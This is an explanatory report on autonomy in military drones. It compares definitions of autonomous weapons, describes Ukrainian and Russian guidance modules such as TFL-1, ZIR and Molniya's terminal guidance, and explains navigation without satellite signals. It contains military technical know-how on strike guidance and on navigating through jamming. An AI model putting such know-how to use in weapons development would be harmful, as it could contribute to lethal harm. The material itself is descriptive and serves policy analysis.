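# Autonomy in Military Drones: From Separate Navigation, Targeting and Strike Modules to Fully Autonomous Platforms

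## What makes a drone autonomous

A military drone is an aircraft without a crew on board. Most attack drones still have a pilot, who flies them remotely by video. The first-person-view (FPV) drone, one of the most common weapons of the war in Ukraine, is small and cheap, and its pilot steers it using live video from a camera in its nose. A loitering munition is an explosive drone that can wait over an area before it attacks. Both normally need a data link, the radio or cable connection that carries video to the operator and commands to the drone. Jamming blocks radio or satellite signals, which can cut a radio link or leave a drone unable to determine its position. In response, engineers have moved parts of the pilot's work into onboard software. Manufacturers, soldiers and journalists call the resulting drones autonomous, often without saying which parts of the pilot's work the software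 does.

Engineers call a machine autonomous in a task if it carries out the task without anyone directing it. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) distinguish this from the autonomy of persons, which involves free choice and responsibility and which no drone has. They treat machine autonomy as a matter of degree, to be assessed separately for each thing the machine does.

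### The strike sequence

An attack by drone runs through eight steps.

1. Navigate: the drone gets to the area and keeps track of its own position.
2. Search: its sensors, usually cameras, scan for possible targets.
3. Recognise: a person or a program works out what an object in the picture is, say a tank, a lorry or a tractor.
4. Select: one particular object or person becomes the target.
5. Authorise: someone with the authority to do so permits the attack.
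6. Approach: the drone covers the last distance, correcting its course if the target moves.
7. Strike: the warhead explodes, or the drone releases its weapon.
8. Assess: a person or a program checks what the attack hit and whether another is necessary.

American officers divide much the same chain into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Selecting and authorising are separate steps in the longer list because software can propose a target and then wait for a person's permission. A commander can also give permission at launch, before any target has appeared, and much of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns that possibility.

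Software can take over any one of these steps and leave the others to people. For example, a drone may navigate autonomously across a jammed front line, then circle until a person watching its video picks a target vehicle. Lundgren and Wood therefore want definitions to name the automated functions, and they point out that these functions carry very different risks. They worry much less about software that tracks a target a person has identified than about software that finds the target and leaves the tracking to a person, although each automates a single task.

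The number of automated functions is a poor guide to how autonomous a drone is. A drone that navigates, approaches and assesses by itself may still attack only what its operator chose, while one that needs help with navigation may select its own targets.

### The Pentagon's categories and the loop

Definitions usually start from the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), an internal policy directive on autonomy in weapons. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack, and engaging means attacking.

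An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is still an autonomous weapon system, but its design lets an operator step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

A semi-autonomous weapon system, by contrast, is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and steer the weapon in, but the operator must choose the target. The Department of Defense also puts "fire and forget" missiles that lock on only after launch in this category. The operator chooses their target indirectly, because the crew must fire so that the intended target is probably the only one within the seeker's view when the seeker switches on.

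Campaigners and academics more often describe autonomy by where the human stands in relation to a loop, a scheme that Human Rights Watch published in 2013. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, a person can watch an attack and stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop an attack once the weapon is active. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026), Noah Tan roughly matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones.

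The two schemes match only roughly because the loop describes what a person can do during an attack, while the Pentagon's categories depend on who picked the target. A fire-and-forget missile counts as semi-autonomous even though its crew may be unable to stop it after launch. Jamming can cause a mismatch too, because a supervisor who loses the data link can no longer see or stop the drone. If it keeps attacking, it has moved from "on the loop" to "out of the loop" in mid-flight, with no change to its software.

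### Four drones

Four simple cases show where the line falls.

| Drone | Who picks the target | Category under the directive | Place of the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone under manual control until impact | The pilot, by video | Outside its scope | In the loop throughout |
| FPV drone that finishes its flight after lock-on | The pilot, at lock-on | Semi-autonomous | In the loop until lock-on |
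| Drone with fixed coordinates | A planner, before launch | Semi-autonomous | In the loop until launch |
| Drone that searches an area for a type of target | Software, after launch | Autonomous, and operator-supervised if a person can intervene | On or out of the loop |

The pilot of a manually flown drone searches for, recognises and selects the target and steers the drone to it. If the pilot loses the link, the attack usually fails. The US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons, reprinted with comments in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023), excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided missiles. An FPV drone under manual control for the whole flight seems to belong with them.

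In the lock-on case, the pilot finds a vehicle and marks it in the image. Software then tracks the vehicle and steers the drone into it, which engineers call terminal guidance. If jamming cuts the link after lock-on, the attack continues, and the drone's category stays the same because a person chose the target. If the tracking slips onto a neighbouring car, the drone has malfunctioned, but its category still doesn't change. A drone designed to pick a new target after losing the first would belong to a different category.

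The sales term "last mile" autonomy covers two kinds of weapon, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). Some make the final target selection themselves, within limits that people set beforehand. Others use autonomy as a fallback, so that a mission can continue when electronic interference breaks the connection. A buyer or reporter who hears only "last mile" cannot tell whether the software carries out a person's choice of target or makes its own.

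The drone with fixed coordinates may fly for hours without a link, much longer than the lock-on drone spends on its own. A planner has already chosen the place, so the software selects nothing and does not need to recognise what is there. On a plain reading of the directive, this is an individual target selected by an operator. The danger is instead that the target will have driven away and the drone will hit whatever is at that point. Even Gubrud (2015), a severe critic of the Pentagon's categories, was willing to leave weapons that guide themselves to geographic coordinates out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, since other treaties had dealt with them.

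An area-search drone counts as autonomous under the 2023 directive. Suppose an operator marks out ten square kilometres, sets the software to look for armoured vehicles and launches the drone. The operator has chosen the area, the type of object and the moment of launch, but under the directive this does not amount to selecting a target. The directive defines a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, which excludes a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. The launch activates the drone, and the definition of autonomy depends on what the weapon can do after that. At launch, nobody has picked a vehicle, and the one the drone will hit may not have entered the area yet. The operator does not know which vehicle it will attack, when it will attack, or who will be standing nearby.

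Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, calls the new definition of "specific target groups" the most significant clarification in the revised text. The phrase had caused considerable confusion.

Weapons of this kind are older than the current wave of AI. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, detects and attacks enemy radar transmitters, and according to Just Security it arguably met the Pentagon's technical definition of an autonomous weapon. Software on a small drone may now be able to look for a wider range of targets. A small design change can make the area-search drone semi-autonomous, such as having it send its operator a picture and wait for approval. If it instead attacks unless the operator objects in time, it remains autonomous, though supervised.

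### The dispute over precision

Whether these definitions are precise enough remains an open question, partly because the White House ordered a review of the directive in 2026. In Just Security, Tan tests the new definition with a hypothetical attack on a tank formation. Aerial reconnaissance spots the formation, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may now search the area for individual tanks. The commander chose a specific group, but a camera can hardly distinguish a tank that belonged to it from another of the same model, so an attack that began as semi-autonomous becomes an area search on the way. In Tan's view, this arguably breaks the chain of human judgment and leaves it unclear whether the commander would be held responsible for an unlawful strike.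 Tan wants the Pentagon to specify how tightly bounded a group must be, but sees no need for new categories.

The definitions also seem to overlap. An autonomous weapon is one that "can" select and engage targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one that "is intended" to attack only targets an operator has selected. A drone that can choose targets itself, but whose crew always makes the final choice, seems to fit both. Just Security gives the example of the Altius 600 and 700, drones from the American company Anduril that can recognise and track targets on their own. Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, the operator makes the final decision on each attack, which would make them semi-autonomous in use. Tan concludes that a military's decision to let a weapon act alone matters as much as the weapon's ability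 to do so. A military can use this rule to classify its own weapons, but it helps outsiders less, because they cannot learn the crew's orders from a brochure or wreckage.

Brian Cox, a retired US Army lawyer, goes further in the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, criticizing both classification schemes for measuring only the degree of human involvement. Cox's replacement would also record a weapon's purpose, what autonomy contributes to its functions, and the programming method behind them. C-RAM, a defensive system that shoots down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, can be semi-autonomous, human-supervised or autonomous under one scheme, and have a human in, on or out of the loop under the other, depending on its mode. This example is a good argument against giving a whole weapon one label, but a weaker one against the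 categories themselves, because a military can label each mode separately. The 2023 revision moves toward doing so. Scharre notes that having a semi-autonomous mode no longer exempts a weapon from senior review if it also has an autonomous one.

The oldest and most radical of these criticisms is Gubrud's. Writing about the 2012 version of the directive, he observed that a semi-autonomous weapon could have every technical ability of an autonomous one, including the ability to seek and identify targets, so long as a person had done the "selecting". An operator could even select before the search began. Yet the directive didn't define what counted as selecting, or say whether a name, a type, a location or a pattern of behaviour would be enough. Gubrud's main example was the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile. Its maker's video showed it searching for an enemy fleet and picking out one ship with no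 human in contact. The Pentagon classed the missile as semi-autonomous, but this is still disputed, and Wood and colleagues list it among autonomous weapons already in use.

Gubrud's alternative, "autonomy without mystery", counts a weapon as autonomous if it needs no further human intervention to complete an attack. Hitting what its user intended means only that the weapon did not malfunction. By this test, the lock-on drone becomes autonomous at lock-on, and the drones with fixed coordinates or a search area do so at launch. The test is easier to apply than one that depends on what an operator meant, but it puts a drone that strikes the tank its pilot marked in the same class as one that finds its own target. Gubrud accepted this drawback and proposed to exempt or restrict types of weapon one by one. Under the 2023 definition, naming a type of target is no longer enough, which settles one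 of the questions from 2015. How a weapon should choose among several targets when it can hit only one remains open.

The underlying disagreement is about who makes the targeting decision. Cox holds that the engineers who programmed C-RAM make it and the machine carries it out. Gubrud replies, in effect, that recognition software produces a score, and because the threshold for attack can never be complete certainty, something on board must settle doubtful cases. Both descriptions are true of the area-search drone, because engineers wrote the rule and the drone applies it to a scene that no engineer or operator has looked at.

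Lundgren and Wood try to resolve the dispute by giving up on a single definition. Their base definition, in a November 2026 draft, covers machine-based weapon systems that, if they function properly, can "identify, select, and engage targets without contemporaneous human input" once activated. Its core comes from the Pentagon's definition. "Machine-based" excludes attack dogs and human soldiers, which the American wording does not clearly do, and the clause about proper functioning means that a broken weapon is still covered. Of the four drones, only the area-search drone counts as autonomous, as before. But the base definition has no exception for specific target groups, so a drone that picks its own tank from a formation its commander chose would seem to be autonomous under it and semi-autonomous under the directive.

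Lundgren and Wood concede that their base definition, like the Pentagon's, is too broad for most purposes. On the usual reading, even landmines and missile interceptors count as autonomous weapons. They intend users to add terms for the level of autonomy, the functions it covers, and whether the weapon attacks people or equipment. They prefer this to a stricter definition like the British defence ministry's in 2017, which reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Under that definition, Britain could declare that it had no autonomous weapons. In 2026 a United Nations expert group agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons that is close to the American one but adds that the attack results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood find this too broad as well, because a weapon designed only to destroy equipment can still kill, for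 instance when debris falls on a town.

Everyday usage is looser in Ukraine, the source of much of the evidence about AI in drones. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, found no formal Ukrainian definition of autonomy or of autonomous weapons. Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" for any unmanned vehicle, or for one with a basic automatic function such as navigation. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People steered the machines by remote control, though the attack could easily be mistaken for one by autonomous machines. Contractors add to the confusion because, as Just Security warns, they describe their products in whatever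 terms win contracts. A Ukrainian report of an "autonomous drone" may therefore refer to a remotely piloted machine, or to one that flies only its last few hundred metres on its own.

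## How today's drones divide the work among modules

An FPV drone that can fly its last few hundred metres alone usually combines products from more than one company. One firm builds the aircraft, and another sells the small computer that takes over near the target. The pilot uses the defence ministry's network to find out where to fly. People make most of the connections between these parts during a mission.

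### The parts and what passes between them

The airframe is the aircraft itself, with its motors, battery and payload. In Ukraine it is usually a quadcopter, which has four propellers. In March 2025, CSIS, a Washington think tank, described how crews turn one basic quadcopter into an attack drone, a bomber, a scout or a radio relay by changing its equipment.

The flight controller is a small onboard computer that turns steering commands into motor speeds and keeps the aircraft steady. It holds no information about targets. On a plain FPV drone, all its commands come from the pilot.

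An autonomy module is a second computer, usually smaller than a bar of soap, with its own software and sometimes its own camera. It analyses the camera picture and, for part of the flight, sends the flight controller the steering commands that would otherwise come from the pilot. The flight controller carries out the module's commands in much the same way as the pilot's, so a firm can add a module to a drone that somebody else designed.

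The operator's station consists of a screen or goggles, a hand controller and one end of the data link. The link also carries the command to lock on.

Delta, the Ukrainian defence ministry's battle-management network, supports the drone operator. It takes in tens of terabytes of video, photographs, sound recordings and text a day, which analysts and software turn into a digital map of enemy positions. Almost every unit commander can open the map on a phone or tablet. Delta's VEZHA component streams live drone video so that several people can watch the same feed and log the tanks, artillery strikes and wrecks they see. Software ranks the feeds to put active combat ahead of empty fields, but in early 2025 people still did most of the classifying and logging. A separate program, Griselda, extracts locations from intercepted Russian conversations and soldiers' chat messages and adds them to the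 map.

Little information passes between these parts. Delta gives the pilot a location, the pilot steers the drone there and marks one object in the picture, and the module steers the drone towards that object. In the missions CSIS describes, Delta sends nothing directly to the module. If the map shows friendly troops beside the target, only the pilot or the pilot's commander can change the attack in response.

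### One mission from tasking to damage assessment

In an attack on a Russian lorry a few kilometres behind the front, for example, a reconnaissance drone might film the lorry, an analyst watching the video might mark it on the Delta map, and a commander might assign the attack to an FPV crew. The crew's drone might carry VGI-9, which manufacturers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used targeting systems.

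The pilot first enters a PIN code, which prevents an enemy who captures the drone from using its targeting function. The pilot then flies towards the marked place by video, while the screen shows the level of radio interference. If jamming becomes heavy, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode, which holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed zone. This mode is only modestly autonomous, since the drone does not calculate its position.

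The pilot looks for the lorry near the marked place, using an enlarged section of the picture in a corner of the screen. Once sure of the target, the pilot locks on, and the module steers the drone from then on. The pilot can still shift the point of impact slightly while the link lasts, but the attack continues even if the link fails.

The explosion destroys the attack drone and its camera, so the crew's video stops before it can show the damage. The crew needs a second drone overhead to see what the attack did. People watching the second drone's video judge the damage and log the result, and the commander decides whether to send another attack drone.

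| Step | Who or what does the work | What passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Tasking | Another drone films the lorry; an analyst and a commander assign it | A location on the Delta map |
| Navigate | The pilot; the module holds a straight course through jamming | Video to the pilot, steering commands to the drone |
| Search | The pilot, by video | A closer view of the area |
| Recognise | The pilot; some modules mark possible targets on the screen | A judgement that this is the lorry |
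| Select | The pilot | A mark on one object in the picture |
| Authorise | The pilot or a commander, before lock-on | Permission to attack |
| Approach | The module; the pilot can adjust while the link lasts | Steering commands to the flight controller |
| Strike | The warhead, on impact | The end of the video |
| Assess | Another drone films; people judge the damage | A new entry on the map |

The module has full control of only the approach, which usually takes less than a minute. The mission involves at least two drones and several people, each with part of the information about the target.

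### Why the work is split

Ukrainian developers tend to automate one function and sell it as a separate product, which suits an industry of many small firms. Between the full-scale invasion and early 2025, Ukraine added more than 200 domestic types of unmanned aircraft to its arsenal, and it approved 140 designs and configurations in the first nine months of 2024 alone. A start-up with good tracking software could hardly build an aircraft for each role, but it can sell the software to companies that build them. It can also rewrite the software when Russian tactics change, without waiting for anyone to redesign a drone.

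The price of the aircraft limits what a module can cost. *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026) describes the Vyriy 15, an attack drone in the $500 class with built-in terminal guidance. Since most such drones fly only once, a computer costing several hundred dollars would roughly double the price of each attempted strike. Developers therefore write software for cheap chips, often starting from open-source code.

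Cheap chips in turn favour small models. Video arrives at 30 or more frames a second, and recognition software that takes too long over each frame falls behind a moving target. A small model can keep up if it has a narrow job. The Avengers, the team that develops recognition software for Delta, found that several small models, each trained on one kind of footage, were much more accurate than a single general one. Small models are also quick to retrain. Far larger models run in data centres, but as Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* points out, a drone most needs autonomy when it has lost its connection and can't reach them.

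Official approval reinforces the split. Ukraine "codifies" military equipment, registering each item under a system aligned with NATO standards before buying it in quantity. By early 2025 the military had begun to codify autonomy modules as separate items, with guidelines for fitting them. This lets a ministry buy modules separately and a drone maker choose among approved ones.

Practice in 2026 looks more mixed, because officials also approve whole drones with the module inside. One example, according to 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026), is TAF Industries' Kolibri 10 Advance, which carries a module from The Fourth Law. In September the defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster, held their first large trial of AI-guided drones under a single scenario. According to InternetUA's *Дрони з машинним зором*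 (2026), each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it without the pilot's help. Six of seven entrants passed and were recommended for purchase. Such a trial tests the aircraft, camera and module together, so a good module in a poor airframe would fail.

### Two products: TFL-1 and ZIR

The Fourth Law, founded in Kyiv in 2023, makes TFL-1, a module with a camera and a small computer board running its software. Its basic purpose is to guide the drone through the last part of the flight, about 500 metres according to Defence Connect's *The Fourth Law announces successful results with FPV drone final approach autonomy*. It also has a cruise function.

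The company showed CSIS how the handover works. The pilot searched for a target without the software's help, found a moving lorry in the zoomed part of the picture, and flipped one switch. A red square appeared around the lorry, and the software took control. One algorithm followed the target and another flew the aircraft, while a neural network kept redrawing the target's outline as it moved.

CSIS gives a price of $50 to $100 for the TFL-1 module, and Kyiv Independent later put it at roughly $70. According to Stanislavova (2026), in *The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Merge*, the company says that TFL-1 adds about 10% to the cost of a drone and makes missions two to four times as likely to succeed. The cost claim is plausible but depends on the drone. The Vyriy-10-TFL-1, which has the module built in, costs 18,500 hryvnias, or somewhat under $500, according to Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The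 Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones*. A $70 module would be about a sixth of that. The company's lower figure may refer to more expensive drones, or account for the module's camera replacing one the drone would need anyway.

Even small differences in price matter to Ukrainian units, because some of them buy their own equipment. These units earn points for destroying Russian equipment or killing or wounding Russian soldiers, and can spend them on Brave1's online marketplace, where a point buys roughly 10,000 hryvnias' worth of equipment. The Vyriy drone therefore costs just under two points, and a unit can compare it with a cheaper drone that has no module.

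UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, describes TFL-1 as designed for "plug-and-play integration" with existing FPV drones. This is a sales description, and public accounts don't give an installation time. The claim is most plausible for the common quadcopter sizes the module was made for. By December 2026 the company's guidance was also in use on interceptors, bombers and long-range drones, which vary much more.

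The ZIR kit, from the Ukrainian company ZIR System, also combines a camera with a small computer, but it takes on more of the pilot's work by detecting possible targets itself. Its software can identify a range of objects, including tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry, minivans and civilian cars. An object it identifies isn't necessarily a lawful target, so the pilot or the mission rules must still determine what may be attacked.

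According to CSIS, ZIR detects and locks on to targets from one kilometre away, can operate autonomously for up to three kilometres, and can hit vehicles moving at up to 64 km/h. CSIS gives no price. Fitting the kit to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month. The company has ready-made settings for standard quadcopters, but each new model needs manual adjustment. For fixed-wing aircraft, it supplies the essential wiring and components, and the drone maker has to work out the balance and camera position.

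ZIR System has also been developing a version of its product that could receive a mission before launch, fly without communications, and find and attack targets within a set zone. By the definitions in the Pentagon's directive, this would turn an aid for a semi-autonomous drone into the core of an autonomous weapon, perhaps without any visible change to the hardware.

### How many drones carry modules

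In 2024 the Ukrainian military began buying 10,000 drones with AI features. Ukrainian companies built nearly 2 million drones that year, including more than 1.5 million FPVs, so the order equalled about half a percent of production. The 10,000 figure, from CSIS, covers drones purchased rather than drones in use, and it may leave out modules that manufacturers or units had acquired in other ways.

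Later descriptions suggest that the use of AI on drones grew rapidly. Kyiv Independent, apparently writing in autumn 2025, called AI "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones, mostly as terminal guidance. In the same article, Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, says she suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

The largest public figure for 2026 comes from The Fourth Law and its sister company Odd Systems, which makes cameras. The two announced a merger in December. Their products are on hundreds of thousands of combat drones from over 200 manufacturers, and more than 70 Ukrainian military units use the autonomy systems, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026). The first figure combines cameras and autonomy modules. Thermal cameras alone could account for it, since Odd Systems has made hundreds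 of thousands of them, according to its founder. The number of military units is more informative, but it doesn't show how many guided drones each unit flies.

The defence ministry says hits using AI guidance rose tenfold between January and early September 2026, InternetUA reports, but it gave no starting number. Some of the rise must come from the greater supply of drones. The ministry's procurement agency had contracted four times as many drones in 2026 as in 2025, according to LB.ua's *Міноборони у 2026 році законтрактувало на 300 більше дронів ніж торік* (2026). Deliveries of FPV drones rose almost 3.7-fold, according to h.ua's *Міноборони* (2026), which cites the same statement. If all FPV hits had grown as fast as deliveries, the share using AI guidance would have risen less than threefold. This estimate is rough because the figures cover different periods.

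A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable behind it as its data link, which leaves no radio signal to jam. Its pilot can normally steer all the way to impact, which removes the main reason for buying a guidance module, although a maker could still fit one for pilots who struggle with moving targets. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth.

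Together, these figures make it very likely that the share of Ukrainian drones with a module is now far above the 0.5% of 2024, but they are not enough to determine whether it is 10% or 50%.

### Russia's route

Officially, Russia's approach is much more centralised. Presidential decrees and national strategies set targets for AI and unmanned aircraft, and in February 2026 Vladimir Putin created a presidential commission on AI whose members include the defence minister and the head of the FSB, the security service. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, compares these plans with what Russian forces have used and finds that the plans are a poor guide.

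Kronshtadt, a private company that relied on government contracts and worked with a state research institute, came nearest to the centralised ideal. It designed large drones whose software was meant to help operators and eventually coordinate swarms. Ukrainian forces repeatedly shot down its Orion drone, and specialists who examined the wrecks found no advanced onboard computing. Bondar found no confirmed use of the swarms. By August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

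Molniya, a fixed-wing attack drone made of foam and plywood, was first built by civilian engineers and volunteers in their garages. After it proved useful at the front, the Russian state paid to expand production and put the company Sudoplatov in charge. The basic version reportedly cost about $300 at first. All versions in mass production now include simple terminal guidance. Once the operator has locked on to a moving, high-contrast object, the guidance system follows it but does not classify it. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model and about 400 Lancets, a loitering munition that costs around $50,000.

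The Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, splits the work between aircraft. A reconnaissance drone finds a possible target and sends video to a ground station. People there choose the target, and the station sends its coordinates and selected images to the Lancet. Ukrainian crews also use one drone to find targets for another, but ZALA supplies both aircraft and the data system that connects them. Only some of its models belong to this system. Bondar infers from an operator's interview that the Lancet's guidance shares software with ZALA's civilian drones, which inspect pipelines and look for fires.

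Russia and Ukraine therefore differ mainly in who puts the parts together. In Ukraine, module firms negotiate with one drone maker after another, and buyers can often get the same aircraft with or without guidance. With Molniya, the Russian state picked a complete drone that already worked and scaled up its production, guidance included. This avoids much of the work of fitting modules to different drones, but improvements then depend on fewer designs, and the state has to pick well. Neither country is fully centralised or fully decentralised. Andrei Belousov, Russia's defence minister, has praised "garage-level development and assembly", while Ukraine's many small firms depend on a central network, a central procurement agency and now a common trial.

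The evidence on Russia is also weaker, because Bondar had much less direct access to manufacturers there than in Ukraine and worked from official documents, media reports, more than 150 Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. One Russian drone, the V2U, departs entirely from the division of labour, since recent examples carry no equipment for communicating with an operator.

### What the split costs

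The most obvious drawback is the work of fitting modules to different drones. If one module takes three weeks to adapt to one type of drone, a single team needs more than a year to adapt it to twenty. Rival modules and new versions of the same aircraft multiply this work. For example, the night version of The Fourth Law's own attack drone, which has a thermal camera, needed separate approval, according to 24 Канал's *Працює вночі та під РЕБ* (2026). Some of this work only makes parts from different companies compatible, without giving the drone any new ability.

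The cause of a failure can also be hard to find. When a drone misses, the fault may lie with the camera, the tracking software, the airframe's balance or the pilot's timing, and three companies may each have reason to blame another. Roman Medvediev, who ran Odd Systems and now heads the merged company's camera business, cited this kind of mismatch as a reason to merge: "we can tune our cameras even more closely to what autonomy needs."

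A deeper problem is that the functions share no common picture of the battlefield. The analyst's map may show that a lorry is already a wreck, or that Ukrainian infantry have moved in beside it, but the module has only its own camera view and the pilot's mark. While the data link works, the pilot can make up for this by breaking off the attack. Once the link fails, updates to the map can no longer reach the drone. The Ukrainian military's long-term aim is a live picture that every autonomous system can use directly, but as of March 2025 CSIS described this as a vision that current technology could not support.

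Engineers have tried having one drone send images of a target to another. In a test that Kyiv Independent describes, a V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone costing about a million dollars, photographed a parked civilian car from every angle. It sent the images to a cheap attack drone, which used them to find the car with its own camera. Light rain blurred that camera and sent the drone off course for some 20 minutes before it recovered and reached the car. The operators never touched the controls. Images taken earlier can't show the attack drone whether the scene has changed, for example if a school bus has since parked beside the target.

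Splitting the work among many firms has not spread the supply risk either, because their products need similar components. The Fourth Law's communications director told Militarnyi that dependence on Chinese components is at a critical level. The company plans to make thermal sensors in Europe and the United States and expects the first products in 2027. After the merger, it will keep cameras and autonomy as separate business lines, and it still intends to adapt its guidance to hundreds of different drones.

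## Navigating without satellite signals or a pilot

A drone with a working satellite receiver can fix its position to within a few metres. Signals from the American GPS and its foreign counterparts are very weak when they reach the ground, so even a small transmitter can drown them out nearby. A pilot can still navigate by following roads and tree lines for as long as the video link lasts. If jamming cuts that link too, the drone's own computer has to estimate its position.

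The drone's computer can estimate its position by inertial dead reckoning, which adds up the drone's movements since its last known position, by visual odometry, which measures how the ground shifts from one camera image to the next, or by scene matching, which compares the camera view with stored pictures of the area. Engineers usually combine these methods because the errors of dead reckoning and odometry grow throughout a flight, while scene matching can supply a fresh position but doesn't always find one.

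### Dead reckoning and drift

Inertial dead reckoning continuously estimates a drone's position and orientation using accelerometers, which measure changes in speed, and gyroscopes, which measure turns. The computer adds up the accelerations to get a speed and direction, then adds those up to get a distance from the start. The method needs no light, map or radio signal, so jamming has no effect on it.

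Inertial navigation typically fails by drifting. Suppose an accelerometer reads too high by 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the pull of gravity. The position error is half that figure times the square of the time in seconds, or 18 m after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. Better sensors drift more slowly but cost more. Motor vibration makes the drift worse, as Werner, Čapek and colleagues (2025) found in *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* when the damping around their drone's sensors failed. Their compass, meant to keep the heading accurate, was at times wrong by up to 30 degrees, and they confirmed that compasses are unreliable near buildings and reinforced concrete.

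Engineers often express the drift of a whole navigation system as a percentage of the distance flown. At an illustrative 2 percent, a drone is 100 m from its computed position after 5 km and 400 m away after 20 km. If the computer then matches the camera view to a stored image with an accuracy of 20 m, the error falls to 20 m. It starts growing again at once, and 5 km later it could be about 120 m, compared with 500 m without the match. The error therefore depends more on the distance flown since the last good match than on the length of the whole flight.

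### Visual odometry

Visual odometry estimates a drone's movement from successive camera images. Software picks out distinctive points in one image, such as the corner of a roof, finds them again in the next, and calculates the camera movement that would explain the shift. This produces a track relative to the starting point. A single camera can't establish the scale of that track, because a low, slow flight and a high, fast one can produce the same pictures. Most systems therefore add accelerometers and gyroscopes, a combination called visual-inertial odometry.

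Navigation by camera fails when the images contain too few details to track, and it becomes less accurate with height. *ROVO* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the ground is far away, moving the camera sideways hardly changes the view, so a small error in locating a point can produce a large error in the estimated direction of travel. A longer lens restores detail but narrows the field of view, which creates a similar problem. Turning the camera still shifts the whole image, however far away the ground is, so the paper's software, developed at China's National University of Defense Technology, estimates only which way the camera points. In simulation, its average orientation error was about a tenth of a conventional system's, but a drone would still need another source for its position.

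The X10D, a reconnaissance drone from the American company Skydio, has six wide-angle navigation cameras. Skydio's team told CSIS that the drone's visual-inertial navigation at first worked only below 30 m, because there were too few usable visual features from higher up. Skydio raised the limit to 300 m by improving its geometric software and drawing on a large store of its own data, which made the drone much more practical for reconnaissance over open battlefields and cities. The 300 m figure is the company's own and doesn't show how far the drone's position estimate drifts at those heights.

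In *Evaluation of Monocular SLAM Systems on High-Altitude Nadir UAV Footage* (2026), Spagnolo, Dobrevski and Skočaj of the University of Ljubljana measured the drift of five camera-only systems on downward-looking video, without help from motion sensors or satellites. The best overall, DROID-SLAM, had an average error of 2.88 percent of the path length across the runs it completed. On five short flights at 110 to 120 m, another system had an error of 0.53 percent. On simulated flights of 57 to 84 km over three cities, nearly all the errors were between 1.1 and 3.8 km. On long helicopter flights over mostly rural country, no system produced a usable track.

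Even these errors would have been larger if Spagnolo and colleagues had not first rotated, shifted and rescaled each estimated track to fit the true one as closely as possible. This is a fair way to compare the shapes of tracks, but a drone in flight has no true track to fit its estimate to. On the other hand, a real drone would have motion sensors and an altimeter to help. Only one of the five systems can run entirely without a graphics processor, and three need far more graphics memory than a cheap drone is likely to carry.

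Four of the five can also correct their drift by recognising a place they have passed before. This would help little in a one-way attack, where a drone rarely passes the same place twice. For the same reason, a test flight that returns to its starting point can be easier than an attack of the same length. ZIR System, the Ukrainian module maker, told CSIS of a successful three-mile test flight that returned to its starting point without GPS. At the illustrative drift rate of 2 percent, the drone would have drifted only about 100 m.

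### Scene matching, from cruise missiles to cheap drones

Scene matching needs a camera image, a rough estimate of the drone's position, and stored imagery in which every point has known coordinates. It gives a position on the map, and the error in that position doesn't grow with the distance flown. It typically fails when the software finds no match or, worse, finds a convincing match in the wrong place.

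American Tomahawk cruise missiles used this kind of image matching in the 1980s, with a system called the Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator (DSMAC). Before a mission, analysts chose scenes along the route, turned reconnaissance photographs into reference maps and checked that each map was suitable. In flight, the missile photographed the ground at these places, and its computer compared the pictures with the maps. Elsewhere it could rely on dead reckoning and on terrain contour matching, which compares the changing height of the ground with a stored contour map.

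Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile uses the same principle. Its navigation unit weighs about 20 kg and has a processor designed in the 1980s, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, 2026). A computer the size of a credit card can now do this work, and Russia has put such computers into cheap drones. The maps have also become easier to get. Matching now requires only a downward-facing camera and publicly available satellite imagery, according to *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025).

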